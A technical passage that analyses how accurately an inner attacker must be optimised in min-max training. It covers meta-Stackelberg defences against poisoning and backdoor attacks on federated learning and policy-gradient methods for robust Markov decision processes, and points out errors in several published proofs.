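The second assumption is that the gradients of both players' objectives are Lipschitz in θ and in φ, with constants such as L12 and L22. The third is a PL condition in φ with constant μ. Each player estimates its gradient from a batch of b simulated runs, and the fourth assumption is that the attacker's estimate is unbiased and the mean squared error of either player's estimate is at most σ²/b. Li and colleagues also assume that the gradients are bounded, that θ lies in a compact set, and, for the convergence proof, that φ is unconstrained.

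### The error bound with sampling noise

In the zero-sum case the derivation needs only one change from the noiseless one. Let the attacker climb J(θ, φ) with step size 1/L22 along an estimate ĝ of ∇_φJ. By smoothness, one step gives

J(θ, φ_{k+1}) ≥ J(θ, φ_k) + ∇_φJ·ĝ/L22 − ‖ĝ‖²/(2·L22).

On average ∇_φJ·ĝ equals ‖∇_φJ‖², and ‖ĝ‖² is at most ‖∇_φJ‖² + σ²/b. The expected gain is therefore at least

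‖∇_φJ‖²/(2·L22) − σ²/(2·L22·b).

PL turns the first term into a fraction μ/L22 of the remaining value gap, as before. The second term is the price of the noise. With ρ = 1 − μ/L22,

expected gap after k+1 steps ≤ ρ · (expected gap after k steps) + σ²/(2·L22·b).

Every step adds the same noise term and shrinks all the earlier ones by the factor ρ. Summing the geometric series, with starting gap Δ, gives

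expected gap after N steps ≤ ρᴺΔ + (1 − ρᴺ)·σ²/(2μb).

The remaining two links of the chain are those of the first section. Since the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average,

expected gradient error ≤ L12 · √(2ρᴺΔ/μ + (1 − ρᴺ)·σ²/(μ²b)).

This bound is Lemma 3 of Li and colleagues for zero-sum games, with its constants corrected. They replace Δ by G²/(2μ), which PL allows, where G bounds the length of the attacker's gradient. As N grows, the first term under the root vanishes and the bound levels off at L12·σ/(μ√b). Once the bound is near this limit, the defender gains more from larger batches than from more attacker steps.

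The example J = θφ − φ²/2 from the first section shows the effect. Suppose θ = 1, the step size is 0.5, and each simulated run adds noise of variance 1 to the attacker's gradient. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the defender's gradient, whose true length is 1.

| Attacker steps N | Exact gradients | 100 runs per step | 4 runs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.559 |
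| 2 | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.138 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.066 | 0.290 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.289 |

It is worth running the attacker for three steps with four runs per step, and for about five steps with a hundred runs per step. The general bound, with L22 = 2, gives floors of 0.5 and 0.1 for these two cases, a little under twice the true values.

The floor depends on the step size as well as the batch size. For a shorter step κ, the same derivation gives a floor for the value gap of κ·L22·σ²/(2μb). Halving the step lowers the floor as much as doubling the batch does, but the attacker then needs about twice as many steps to reach it, so the total number of simulated runs is about the same. Taking more steps can remove the noise only if the steps also get shorter.

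The noise need not bias the defender, either. In the example, ∇_θJ is linear in φ, so the attacker's errors push the estimate up as often as down, and a defender that takes small steps would average most of them out. When ∇_θJ is nonlinear in φ, some bias remains. The lemma bounds the size of the error without using this cancellation.

### How the cost grows with accuracy

Li and colleagues define an approximate equilibrium of accuracy ε as a pair of policies at which neither player's gradient is longer than about ε. Their theorem finds one in expectation with

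- on the order of log(1/ε) attacker steps per round,
- on the order of ε⁻² defender steps,
- on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples per iteration.

The proof requires an expected gradient error proportional to ε², so ρᴺ must shrink in proportion to ε⁴. If μ/L22 = 0.1, then ρ = 0.9, and halving ε adds only ln 16/ln(1/0.9) ≈ 26 attacker steps. It also multiplies the batch size by 16 and the number of defender steps by 4, so the total number of simulated runs grows as ε⁻⁶·log(1/ε).

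An error of order ε, rather than ε², is enough for the defender, at least if θ is unconstrained. By the inequality in the first section, a defender step of size 1/L lowers V by at least (‖∇V‖² − e²)/(2L), where e is the length of the error from all sources. Summing over T rounds shows that the average of ‖∇V‖² is at most 2LΔ_V/T plus the average of e², where Δ_V is again the starting value of V minus its minimum. An error of order ε therefore adds only order ε² to this bound. Batches of order ε⁻² achieve this error, and halving ε adds only 13 attacker steps. The ε⁻⁴ probably reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem.

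The theorem also leaves out the noise from sampling K attack types from the list. Li and colleagues note the omission and argue that it does not change the orders. But at a fixed defender step size, this noise adds its own error floor, which more attacker steps or more runs per type will not lower. A server with a short list of types can avoid this noise by running every type in every round.

### Errors in the proof

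The published proof contains several slips. Most of them change only constants, but one affects the theorem as stated.

That one is in the PL assumption. Li and colleagues assume PL for the attacker's reward, which the derivation above needs, and also for the defender's reward R_D:

½‖∇_φR_D‖² ≥ μ (max over φ of R_D − R_D).

But the attacker *lowers* R_D, so the maximum on the right is reached by the attack that harms the defender least. At the attacker's best attack, the gradient of the attacker's reward is zero, and by strict competitiveness so is the gradient of R_D. The inequality then implies that R_D is already at its maximum there, so the most harmful attack does no more harm than the least harmful one. The printed assumptions therefore hold only in games where the attack makes no difference. For the same reason, the quantity that the proof contracts, V minus the defender's current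 reward, has the wrong sign. Deleting the second condition and using PL for the attacker's reward alone fixes this without changing the orders in ε.

The step size is 1/L22 in the theorem and 1/L21 in the proof. In the notation of the published assumptions, L22 bounds the curvature of the defender's reward in φ, and L21 bounds both the curvature of the attacker's reward in φ and a cross term. In a zero-sum game the two curvatures are equal, and 1/L22 is right. In general, the defender's curvature is |c| times the attacker's. If |c| is less than ½, a step of 1/L22 can exceed twice the inverse of the attacker's curvature, and gradient ascent may diverge. Measuring the attacker's reward in the defender's units removes the problem.

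The proof also inverts the factor |c| when converting the value gap into a distance. A gap in the defender's units is |c| times the gap in the attacker's, so the conversion should divide by |c|, but the proof multiplies by it. The same error appears in the contraction factor, which should be 1 − |c|μ/L22 instead of 1 − μ/(|c|·L22). Both errors disappear when |c| = 1. The formula for the batch size has σ² in the denominator, which would mean that noisier gradients need smaller batches. Solving the inequality two lines earlier for the batch size puts σ² in the numerator and keeps the order ε⁻⁴.

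PL bounds the distance only to the *nearest* maximiser, whereas the lemma compares the attacker's position with one chosen in advance. This mismatch is also harmless because, as explained in the first section, all maximisers share one θ-gradient when PL holds and φ is unconstrained. Li and colleagues derive the gradient of V from the implicit function theorem, which needs an invertible matrix of second derivatives and so excludes a continuum of maximisers. The argument of Nouiehed and colleagues does not require invertibility.

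The adaptation step causes a subtler mismatch. In the theory, the attacker maximises its reward averaged over all the adapted defences that sampling might produce, but the algorithm trains it against only one. Adapted defences scatter by about ησ/√b, so this difference shrinks as the batch grows and can be counted with the noise. There may also be a second difference, because the defence adapts to a run in which the attacker takes part, and a strategic attacker would use that run to mislead the adaptation. The definition of the equilibrium seems to allow for this, since the distribution of runs depends on φ, but the attacker's N steps do not account for it. If the definition does allow for it, the attacker converges to a somewhat different attack from the one that defines V, and the discrepancy is of order η however large N and b are.

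### Whether backdoor attacks are strictly competitive

Li and colleagues justify strict competitiveness by citing untargeted attacks, where the attacker's goal is to raise the model's loss and the server's is to lower it. Even in these attacks, their objectives are only approximately opposed, because the attacker's objective averages over the malicious clients' data and the server's averages over all clients' data.

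Backdoor attacks violate the assumption that the attacker's and defender's rewards are negative multiples of each other. In *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, the backdoor attacker minimises a weighted sum of the loss on clean data and the loss on poisoned data. The attacker keeps the clean loss low to avoid detection, and the defender also wants it low, so their rewards are not directly opposed. Moreover, the defender's reward in the 2024 formal model is the negative of the clean loss, which a well-made backdoor hardly changes. The experiments work around this by estimating rewards with simulated triggers.

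Without strict competitiveness, the response term no longer vanishes, and training the attacker for longer makes the estimate converge to the wrong vector. The server could make the theorem apply again by training the attacker on the exact negative of its own reward, including the trigger penalty. It would then be preparing for a more destructive attacker than it expects to meet, which is defensible in a worst-case design.

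### Evidence for and against the PL condition

Li and colleagues concede that the literature offers no theoretical justification for PL here. They rely instead on experiments in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lei and Zhu, 2022), which studies an attacker that tampers with a learner's rewards during training. The 2022 paper's bound for the inner loop is a close precursor of Lemma 3, with the same noise floor, but it uses the growth constant that is four times too strong, which the 2024 version corrects. Li, Lei and Zhu say it is unclear when the value functions of reinforcement learning satisfy PL, and they offer plots in which the length of the gradient stays above the remaining loss gap throughout training.

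The plots are weak support for the federated case. PL must hold at every φ, while the plots cover only the φ visited in particular training runs. If the plots measure the gap from the best value that training reached, a run that stalls at a poor local optimum would also appear to satisfy PL. The plots also concern the learner's objective, since the attacker is in the outer loop in that game, so they don't establish that a trained attacker's objective in federated learning behaves the same way.

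A simple example counts against PL for policy gradients in general. Let the attacker choose a harmful action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)) and earn 1 whenever it does. Its objective is p, the value gap is 1 − p and the gradient is p(1 − p). PL then requires

μ ≤ p²(1 − p)/2.

The right-hand side is 1/16 at p = ½ but only about 0.00005 at p = 0.01, so an attacker that rarely tries the harmful action learns very slowly at first. It goes to zero again as p approaches 1, where the gap closes roughly in proportion to 1/N instead of geometrically. No positive μ works for all φ, and no finite φ attains the maximum. The defender's gradient may still be accurate in the last phase, because the attacker's behaviour barely changes as φ grows. But the chain of bounds relies on the distance to a maximiser, which does not exist here.

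The PL condition can hold on a bounded region of φ, with a constant that depends on the region, but the theorem does not show that the attacker will reach a region where the constant is useful.

### The cheaper Reptile variant

Strict competitiveness removes the second derivatives of the attacker's objective from the calculation. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* points out that the second derivatives of the defender's objective remain because of the adaptation step. For one type, the adapted policy is θ′ = θ − η·h, where h is the sampled gradient of the defender's cost. Changing θ moves θ′ directly and also changes h, so the exact gradient contains a factor I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. It also contains another term because θ affects which runs the defender samples to adapt.

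Estimating H takes many samples. The cheaper variant, called *Reptile* after an existing meta-learning method, omits both corrections and uses the plain gradient at θ′. (Meta-learning researchers usually call this update first-order MAML. Reptile proper, which Li and colleagues describe in an appendix, takes several adaptation steps and moves θ towards the point where they end.)

A two-type example shows the effect of the omission. Let the defender's cost be θ²/2 against the first type and 4(θ − 1)²/2 against the second, with η = 0.1. Adaptation shrinks the distance to the optimum by a factor of 0.9 for the first type and 0.6 for the second. The average cost after adaptation is lowest at θ = 0.64. The Reptile gradient is zero at θ ≈ 0.73, and the gradient without adaptation is zero at θ = 0.8. Reptile therefore recovers a little under half of the shift from 0.8 to 0.64 that adaptation requires.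 Only a smaller η would correct this error, since the example has no attacker that could be trained for longer.

The convergence theorem covers the exact version, but the experiments use Reptile. The proof needs an estimate of the defender's gradient that is right on average. Extending it to Reptile would require adding Reptile's bias to e, and progress would then be guaranteed only until ‖∇V‖ fell to the size of that bias. Li and colleagues cite an argument from the original Reptile work that the biased gradient still points in a useful direction, which is plausible for small η.

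### What the experiments used and found

In the experiments, 100 clients train image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and the server picks 10% of the clients in each round. The untargeted attacks come from two fixed methods, IPM and LMP, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The backdoor attacks come from BFL, in which every malicious client uses the same trigger; DBA, which divides the trigger among them; and another trained attacker.

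Pre-training runs for 100 rounds, with 10 sampled types in each. For each type, the attacker takes N = 10 steps and the defender also takes 10. Both use TD3, an actor-critic method whose policy gradients come from a learned estimate of the value. These gradients are biased, and the theorem requires unbiased ones, so its step count does not carry over directly. If it did, and μ/L22 were 0.1, ten steps would reduce the noiseless bound on the gradient error only to 59% of its starting value. However, the attackers have already trained against standard defences, so the initial gap may be small.

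Li and colleagues report results only for N = 10 and do not report the attacker's remaining gradient when it stops, so we cannot tell from their results whether ten steps were too few, enough or more than necessary.

The defence worked well in most of the tests. The table below gives the average rate at which the model misclassified triggered MNIST images as the attacker wanted, after 250 rounds. The Krum defence keeps updates that lie close to one another, and CRFL limits the length of updates and adds noise.

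| Backdoor attack | Krum | CRFL | Meta-Stackelberg defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFL | 83% | 43% | 1% |
| DBA | 44% | 22% | 23% |
| Trained attacker | 99% | 90% | 21% |

The most detailed comparison on CIFAR-10 involves *meta-RL*, a simpler defence that trains only against fixed attacks and so has no inner loop. When IPM and BFL were used together, meta-RL had an average accuracy of 69% and a backdoor success rate of 0.3%, compared with 31% and 82% for plain averaging. A hand-tuned combination of two standard defences came close to meta-RL, with 68% accuracy and 3% backdoor success. Against DBA alone, the backdoor succeeded 28% of the time with meta-RL and 63% with the best standard defence. These figures support choosing defence settings by reinforcement learning, but they are not evidence about the stopped attacker.

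The most relevant comparison is between meta-RL and the full method when both face the trained untargeted attacker. The full method adapted quickly on both datasets, while meta-RL adapted slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. This resembles a comparison of zero attacker steps with ten, except that the two defences also trained on different lists of attacks. The full method also did slightly better against two unseen adaptive attacks (about 87% accuracy on MNIST) than against the one it trained with (86.5%). This is consistent with the training attack being close to the worst, although the differences are small and come from runs with fixed random seeds.

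Other weaknesses of the simulation probably matter more than the attacker's last few steps, and optimising the attacker perfectly would not have fixed them. When the server built the simulation from 20 real samples instead of 100, accuracy on MNIST under IPM fell from 90% to 69%. On CIFAR-10, when the server did not know the trigger and trained against generated triggers, the backdoor still succeeded nearly half the time at the end.

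The best available evidence directly comparing many inner steps with one comes from the reward-tampering game of Li, Lei and Zhu. The attacker, which runs in the outer loop, multiplies the learner's rewards by a number and adjusts that number by gradient steps. In one scheme it waits until the learner has settled before each adjustment, and in the other it adjusts after every learner step. Li, Lei and Zhu prove that both schemes converge in on the order of ε⁻² outer steps, but the one-step scheme needs a condition stronger than PL.

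Waiting gave more accurate gradients and took fewer adjustments to converge, but it did not reliably give the stronger attack. In a navigation task, the learner's average reward was −11 without an attack, −30 under the patient attacker and −299 under the impatient one. In a task with a simulated running robot, the patient attacker did more damage, with rewards of −63 without an attack, −129 under the patient attacker and −101 under the impatient one. The comparison is rough because the schemes used different step sizes and each figure appears to come from a single trained policy. The navigation result can be explained by the outer problem having several stationary points. The two schemes ended far apart, with reward multipliers of −0.24 and −39.56. An accurate gradient helps the outer player descend from its current point but does not determine which stationary point it reaches.

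## Robust Markov decision processes: accuracy in value instead of in gradient

The error bounds in the earlier sections require that a small value gap puts the attacker near a maximiser and that all maximisers share one θ-gradient. Both conditions can fail in a robust Markov decision process. Several worst attacks may tie and give different gradients, in which case V has no gradient to estimate. The convergence proofs for these problems require the attacker to get close to the worst-case value, but they do not require the defender's gradient to be accurate.

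### Ambiguity sets and rectangularity

A Markov decision process has a finite number S of states and A possible actions in each. A *transition kernel* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. The total discounted cost is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ). Here θ is the table of action probabilities itself, not the weights of a neural network that produces them. In the robust version, the attacker chooses the kernel φ from an *ambiguity set*, which the designer usually builds around a kernel estimated from data.

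A driver takes road A with probability p and road B otherwise. An accident has closed one of the roads, and taking the closed road costs 1. The expected cost is p if A is closed and 1 − p if B is closed, so the worst-case expected cost is V = max(p, 1 − p), which is lowest at p = ½.

The attacker's power depends on which choices the set links. In an *(s,a)-rectangular* set, the attacker chooses the next-state probabilities separately for every state and action, so it could close both roads, and V would be 1 whatever the driver did. An *s-rectangular* set keeps the states separate but can link the actions within a state, as in "one of these two roads is closed". If the same accident also determined which bridge was closed later in the trip, the set would link different states and would not be rectangular in either sense. In an *r-rectangular* set, the attacker chooses r distributions over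 next states independently, and each state-action pair mixes them in fixed proportions.

Dynamic programming computes V efficiently for all three kinds of rectangular set, at least when the sets for each state are simple enough to optimise over. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that computing V is NP-hard for general convex sets, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Very simple sets can make the attacker almost irrelevant. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) shows that if the attacker controls the next state with a fixed probability R at every step, the best robust policy is the best ordinary policy for a discount factor of γ(1 − R).

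### When worst attacks tie

At p = ½ the two closures are equally bad for the driver. V equals ½ + |p − ½|, so it has a kink there and rises in both directions. With ties in general, the slope of V in a direction h is

V′(θ; h) = max over the worst attacks φ at θ of ∇_θJ(θ, φ)·h.

A direction is downhill for V only if it is downhill against every tied attack.

This contradicts a corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem. The corollary states that if the gradient at one worst attack is nonzero, its negative is a descent direction for V. This holds when the worst attack is unique, but Latorre and colleagues (2023) showed that it fails in general. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), they found that a step against the gradient at a single worst attack can raise the worst-case loss.

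Giving the driver a second decision is enough to produce this failure. (This example is new, not Latorre's.) With probability q, the driver also makes a pointless stop that adds ½ to the cost. Ignoring discounting, the total cost is q/2 + p if road A is closed and q/2 + 1 − p if road B is closed. At q = 1 and p = ½, V = 1 and the two attacks tie. Their gradients with respect to (q, p) are (½, 1) and (½, −1). If the attacker reports only the closure of road A, a step of size 0.1 against its gradient moves the driver to q = 0.95 and p = 0.4. Closing road B is then the stronger attack, and V has risen to 1.075. Lowering q alone would have reduced the cost under both closures, so a descent direction did exist.

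V rises along the gradient g of any one worst attack, with a slope of at least ‖g‖². Where V is differentiable, it therefore falls along −g, but at a kink it also rises along −g whenever g has a negative inner product with the gradient of another tied attack. Exact ties are rare in practice, but a finite step that starts near a kink can cross it. For example, starting from p = 0.51, the same step raises V from 1.01 to 1.065.

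Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction, in which the defender keeps several attacks and finds the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. For the driver, the weights are equal and the average is (½, 0), which lowers q and leaves p unchanged. The set of attacks must include the tied ones, but a single run of a stopped attacker produces only one attack.

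### Why a small value gap is enough

The defender can also keep using one attack and give up the requirement that every step lowers V. Suppose that the attacker has reached a point φ whose value gap is at most ε_t, and let g = ∇_θJ(θ, φ). For any other policy y,

V(y) ≥ J(y, φ)

≥ J(θ, φ) + g·(y − θ) − (L11/2)‖y − θ‖²

≥ V(θ) − ε_t + g·(y − θ) − (L11/2)‖y − θ‖².

The first line holds because V is a maximum, the second because ∇_θJ changes at a rate of at most L11 in θ, and the third because of the bound on the value gap. The argument doesn't require J to have a particular shape in φ, or the attacker to be near any particular maximiser.

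With ε_t = 0, this is the subgradient inequality for a *weakly convex* function, meaning one that becomes convex when a large enough quadratic is added, here (L11/2)‖θ‖². When several attacks tie for worst, the gradient at each of them satisfies the inequality and is therefore a *subgradient* of V. A stopped attacker gives an approximate subgradient whose error is the value gap.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a gradient taken at a suboptimal attack can be zero, which makes descent stop too early. The inequality limits this danger. If g = 0, then V(y) ≥ V(θ) − ε_t − (L11/2)‖y − θ‖² for every y, so no nearby policy is better than θ by much more than the value gap ε_t.

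To measure progress across kinks, the proofs use the *Moreau envelope*, a smoothed version of V:

M(θ) = min over y of V(y) + L11‖y − θ‖².

Let θ̂ be the policy that attains the minimum. The envelope is differentiable even where V is not, with ∇M(θ) = 2·L11(θ − θ̂). If this gradient is small, θ is close to a policy that is nearly stationary for V.

Now let the defender take a step of size α against g, project the result back onto the set of valid policies, and call it θ⁺. Let C bound the length of g. Using θ̂ as a candidate in the minimum that defines M(θ⁺) gives

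M(θ⁺) ≤ M(θ) − 2α·L11·g·(θ − θ̂) + α²·L11·C².

The approximate subgradient inequality with y = θ̂, together with the strong convexity of the function that θ̂ minimises, gives

g·(θ − θ̂) ≥ ‖∇M(θ)‖²/(4·L11) − ε_t,

and so

M(θ⁺) ≤ M(θ) − (α/2)‖∇M(θ)‖² + 2α·L11·ε_t + α²·L11·C².

For short steps, the envelope M falls whenever ε_t < ‖∇M‖²/(4·L11). V is convex in the driver's example, so any positive constant can replace L11, and with the constant 1 the envelope equals q/2 + 7/16 + (p − ½)² near the starting point. The driver's bad step, which raised V from 1 to 1.075, lowers M from 0.9375 to 0.9225. On the next step the attacker closes road B, p returns to ½, q falls to 0.9, and V falls to 0.95, so the driver makes progress while zigzagging across the kink.

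The controller in the second section is consistent with the claim that a small value gap suffices, even though its gradient had the wrong sign when the attacker already inflicted more than 99% of the worst-case cost. The true gradient there had a length of only 0.206, and L11 is about 7 near that point, so the condition tolerates a gap of at most about 0.1% of V. Two attacker steps left a gap of 0.8%. The value-based argument also demands a more accurate attacker as the defender nears a stationary point.

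Under the PL condition, the first section's bounds require the value gap to stay below μ‖∇V‖²/(2·L12²). The condition here has the same form but contains neither μ nor L12. However, convergence is slower because the term α²·L11·C² forces the defender to scale its step size as 1/√T over T rounds. Reaching ‖∇M‖ ≤ δ then takes on the order of δ⁻⁴ rounds, compared with δ⁻² for a smooth V.

### Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient

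Wang and colleagues built this argument into an algorithm called *Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient* (DRPG). In round t,

1. the attacker searches for a kernel φ_t with V(θ_t) − J(θ_t, φ_t) ≤ ε_t;
2. the defender takes one step against ∇_θJ(θ_t, φ_t) and projects the result onto the set of valid policies;
3. the tolerance shrinks by at least the discount factor, so that ε_{t+1} ≤ γ·ε_t.

The defender's gradient has norm at most C = √A/(1−γ)², and L11 = 2γA/(1−γ)³. With two actions and γ = 0.9, C is about 141 and L11 is 3,600, while the largest possible total cost is 10. The value gap must then stay below ‖∇M‖²/14,400, which is about 0.007 when ‖∇M‖ is 10 and about 0.00007 when it is 1.

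The theorem states that with steps proportional to 1/√T and ε₀ ≤ √T, on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds produce a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case cost, for any compact ambiguity set. The proof aims to show first that some round has a short ∇M, and then that a short ∇M implies a nearly optimal policy. The first part follows from the inequality for M. The second is disputed, as explained below.

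The stated bound on the number of rounds is also far too large to be a useful guide. For two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a uniform starting distribution, it gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ rounds to come within 1 of the optimum, even with the best step size.

A geometric tolerance schedule makes the early rounds fast. With T ≥ 100 and γ = 0.9, the first tolerance can be 10, which any kernel satisfies, so the attacker doesn't need to take any steps. Later rounds take longer because the tolerance keeps shrinking at the same rate, however slowly the defender improves.

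The amount of computation this takes depends on the inner solver. For rectangular sets, *robust value iteration* repeatedly updates the estimated cost of every state, using the worst kernel for the current estimates. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ. Wang and colleagues also propose projected gradient ascent on the kernel, which needs a convex rectangular set. Its convergence proof uses a *gradient dominance* condition, which bounds the value gap by a constant times the largest first-order gain available within the set. This bound is linear in the gain, whereas PL uses the square of the gradient, and the number of ascent steps given by the proof grows as 1/ε_t².

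The table shows the schedule ε_t = 10 × 0.9ᵗ in the same two-state setting. The sweeps bring the cost estimates within ε_t, but extracting a kernel of the same accuracy takes somewhat more sweeps.

| Round t | Tolerance ε_t | Sweeps of value iteration | Bound on gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.98 | 22 | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 44 | 0.097 | 44 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 0.00027 | 100 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 350 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 350 | 2 × 10³⁹ |

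By round 350 the tolerance is at the limit of double-precision arithmetic. With gradient ascent, the bound on the inner work grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

A less strict schedule would also work, because the proof uses only the sum of the tolerances, which may grow in proportion to √T. A constant tolerance of 1/((1−γ)√T) gives exactly the same bound. For a million rounds and γ = 0.9, this tolerance is 0.01.

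When the tolerance is constant across rounds, it is of order ε² because T is of order ε⁻⁴. Gradient ascent then needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps per round, for a total of order ε⁻⁸ over all T rounds. The published ε⁻⁴ includes only the defender's steps. With value iteration, the inner loop adds only a logarithmic factor.

**Choosing the final policy.** The theorem guarantees that at least one of the T policies is good, and the algorithm picks the one with the lowest measured cost, J(θ_t, φ_t). This can understate V(θ_t) by as much as ε_t, so a policy from an early round may look good only because its attacker stopped early. It would be safer to re-evaluate the candidates with one tight tolerance before choosing. The inner algorithm, as printed, also mistakenly returns the kernel with the lowest cost found, when an attacker should keep the one with the highest.

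Wang and colleagues tested DRPG on randomly generated decision processes of three sizes, with 50 instances of each, and compared its cost with the optimum from robust value iteration. The error fell towards zero for (s,a)-rectangular sets, and they report similar results for s-rectangular ones. They also tested an inventory problem in which a retailer chooses how much to order without knowing the demand exactly. To keep this problem small, they had the attacker adjust a few parameters instead of every transition probability. These parameters reweight an estimated kernel towards chosen states. DRPG found policies with a much lower worst-case cost than ordinary policy gradient did. These results suggest that the method works far better than its bounds guarantee, but the plots do not compare different tolerances, so they do not show how early the attacker could have stopped.

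### Mirror descent, a single loop and non-rectangular sets

Later work changed the defender's step, the inner loop or the ambiguity set. *Mirror descent* replaces the Euclidean distance in the defender's update with another measure. In a common version, the defender multiplies each action's probability by a factor that shrinks with the action's estimated cost, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Li, Lan and Zhao (2022) proved linear convergence to the optimum for (s,a)-rectangular sets, but Wang and colleagues object that this method needs the exact robust cost of every action in every round. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Xu, Ho and Petrik, 2024), a successor to DRPG, uses mirror descent within the double loop but still needs an accurate inner solution.

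Lin, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, remove the inner loop. They criticise DRPG for solving a series of nonconcave problems to increasing accuracy, which makes its true cost worse than ε⁻⁴. Their method, SRPG, works with

J(θ, φ) + (r₁/2)‖θ − θ̄‖² − (r₂/2)‖φ − φ̄‖²,

where θ̄ and φ̄ are slowly moving copies of the policy and the kernel. When r₂ is large enough, the last term makes the attacker's problem strongly concave, like the penalty of Nouiehed and colleagues in the first section. A fixed penalty changes the problem being solved. Here the centre φ̄ follows φ, and the penalty vanishes once the two agree.

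The attacker takes one projected gradient step per round and never has to reach a set tolerance. Lin and colleagues prove a rate of ε⁻⁴ for convex s-rectangular sets, which is the total number of iterations because there is no inner loop. Their analysis needs to bound how fast the defender's gradient changes with φ, as L12 does in the first section. The value-gap argument does not need this bound. In their experiments, SRPG converged faster and more reliably than the double-loop method. However, the proof of global optimality uses the disputed step from Wang and colleagues.

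Without rectangularity, the inner problem is the main obstacle. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the rate of ε⁻⁴ for general sets assumes an oracle that supplies the worst kernel. They study an attacker with one budget β for the whole kernel, measured in an L_p norm, so a larger change in one state leaves less of the budget for the others. This is often more realistic than a rectangular set, which lets the attacker make the worst change in every state at once.

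They split the problem by fixing how much of the budget goes to each state and action. Once this allocation b is fixed, the remaining set is (s,a)-rectangular, and the worst kernel has a simple form: the estimated kernel plus b times a single shift k of probability towards costly states. In terms of costs, the harm done by b and k together is

γ(d·b)(k·v) / (1 − γ·k·v_b).

Here d is how often the policy visits each state under the estimated kernel, v is the cost from each state, and v_b is the total budget the policy would encounter from each state. Both d·b and v_b average the allocation over the policy's actions. The attacker gains by allocating budget to states the policy visits often and by steering the policy towards high-cost states. The denominator accounts for shifted runs that return to states where the attacker has also allocated budget.

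The attacker still has to maximise this expression over b and k. Kumar and colleagues argue that the known proof of NP-hardness doesn't cover these sets, because it relies on ambiguity sets with many linear constraints. Their evaluation algorithms also clearly outperformed brute-force search. If an inner solver needed 1/ε_t² steps to reach a value gap of ε_t, the ε⁻⁸ count derived above would apply here too. A solver that converged faster would reduce that count.

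### Whether a stationary policy is optimal

Even with a perfect attacker, all of these methods reach only a nearly stationary policy. The proofs that this policy is nearly optimal rely on *subgradient dominance*, which means that V exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times a measure of how far the policy is from stationary. Ordinary Markov decision processes have this property if the starting distribution covers every state. Wang and colleagues claimed a version of it for every compact ambiguity set. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) refute the claim in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, using an ambiguity set of only two kernels.

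Their example has states s₁, s₂ and s₊, and the process pays a cost of 1 each time it leaves s₊. It starts in s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.45 each and in s₊ otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Under the first kernel, the transitions are

- from s₁, action a₁ stays in s₁ and action a₂ leads to s₊;
- from s₂, action a₁ leads to s₁ and action a₂ stays in s₂;
- from s₊, both actions lead to s₂.

The second kernel is the same with s₁ and s₂ swapped.

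A policy that always plays a₁ never returns to s₊, and its worst-case cost is 0.1. A policy that always plays a₂ costs 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505 under either kernel, so the kernels tie. From there, let the defender play a₁ with a small probability x in s₁ and y in s₂. To first order, the cost changes by

−0.04x + 7.33y under the first kernel, and 7.33x − 0.04y under the second.

Raising x lowers the cost under the first kernel, because it delays the visit to s₊, and raising y lowers the cost under the second. But the attacker picks the kernel with the larger change in cost, and that change is positive for every small move. The bad policy is therefore a strict local minimum of the worst-case cost. Along the straight path with x = y, the worst-case cost climbs to about 1.94 before it falls to 0.1.

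The attacker's problem here is trivial, since there are only two kernels to compare. The defender has the exact worst-case value and an exact subgradient, yet with a small step size η it stays within 3η of the bad policy forever. More attacker steps cannot change this. The example does not contradict the approximate-subgradient argument, which guarantees only that the defender finds a nearly stationary policy, as it does here.

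Kitamura and colleagues also locate the error in the earlier proof. Costs are nonnegative, so every entry of the defender's gradient is too. The proof replaces the entries of a vector by their maximum inside a product with the *negative* gradient, which reverses the inequality. It therefore bounds a nonnegative quantity above by one that is at most zero, which is possible only if the policy is already optimal. Kitamura had made a different mistake in a 2025 paper on robust problems with constraints. That proof replaced a minimum over the tied gradients by a minimum over their weighted averages. The two minimums can differ because gradients can cancel when averaged. For example, if x ranges from −1 to 1, the minimum over y of the maximum over x of xy is 1 when y must be −1 or 1, but 0 when y may also lie in between.

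A better algorithm would not make the general claim true. Kitamura and colleagues prove, by encoding a standard logic problem (3-SAT), that with a finite set of kernels, finding a policy within ε of the optimum is NP-hard for any ε below 0.5γ³/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9 this threshold is about 3.6, while the largest possible cost is 10. Earlier hardness results left open whether the difficulty lay in evaluating policies or in improving them. Evaluation is easy in this setting, so the difficulty lies in finding a good policy.

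They also give two conditions, either of which restores dominance if the starting distribution covers every state. The first is that each policy has only one worst kernel. The second is that, when worst cases tie, one of them assigns every action in every state at least as high a cost as the others do. Any change that improves the policy under that case then also improves it under the others, so the conflict between x and y can't arise. The table shows what this means for the convergence claims.

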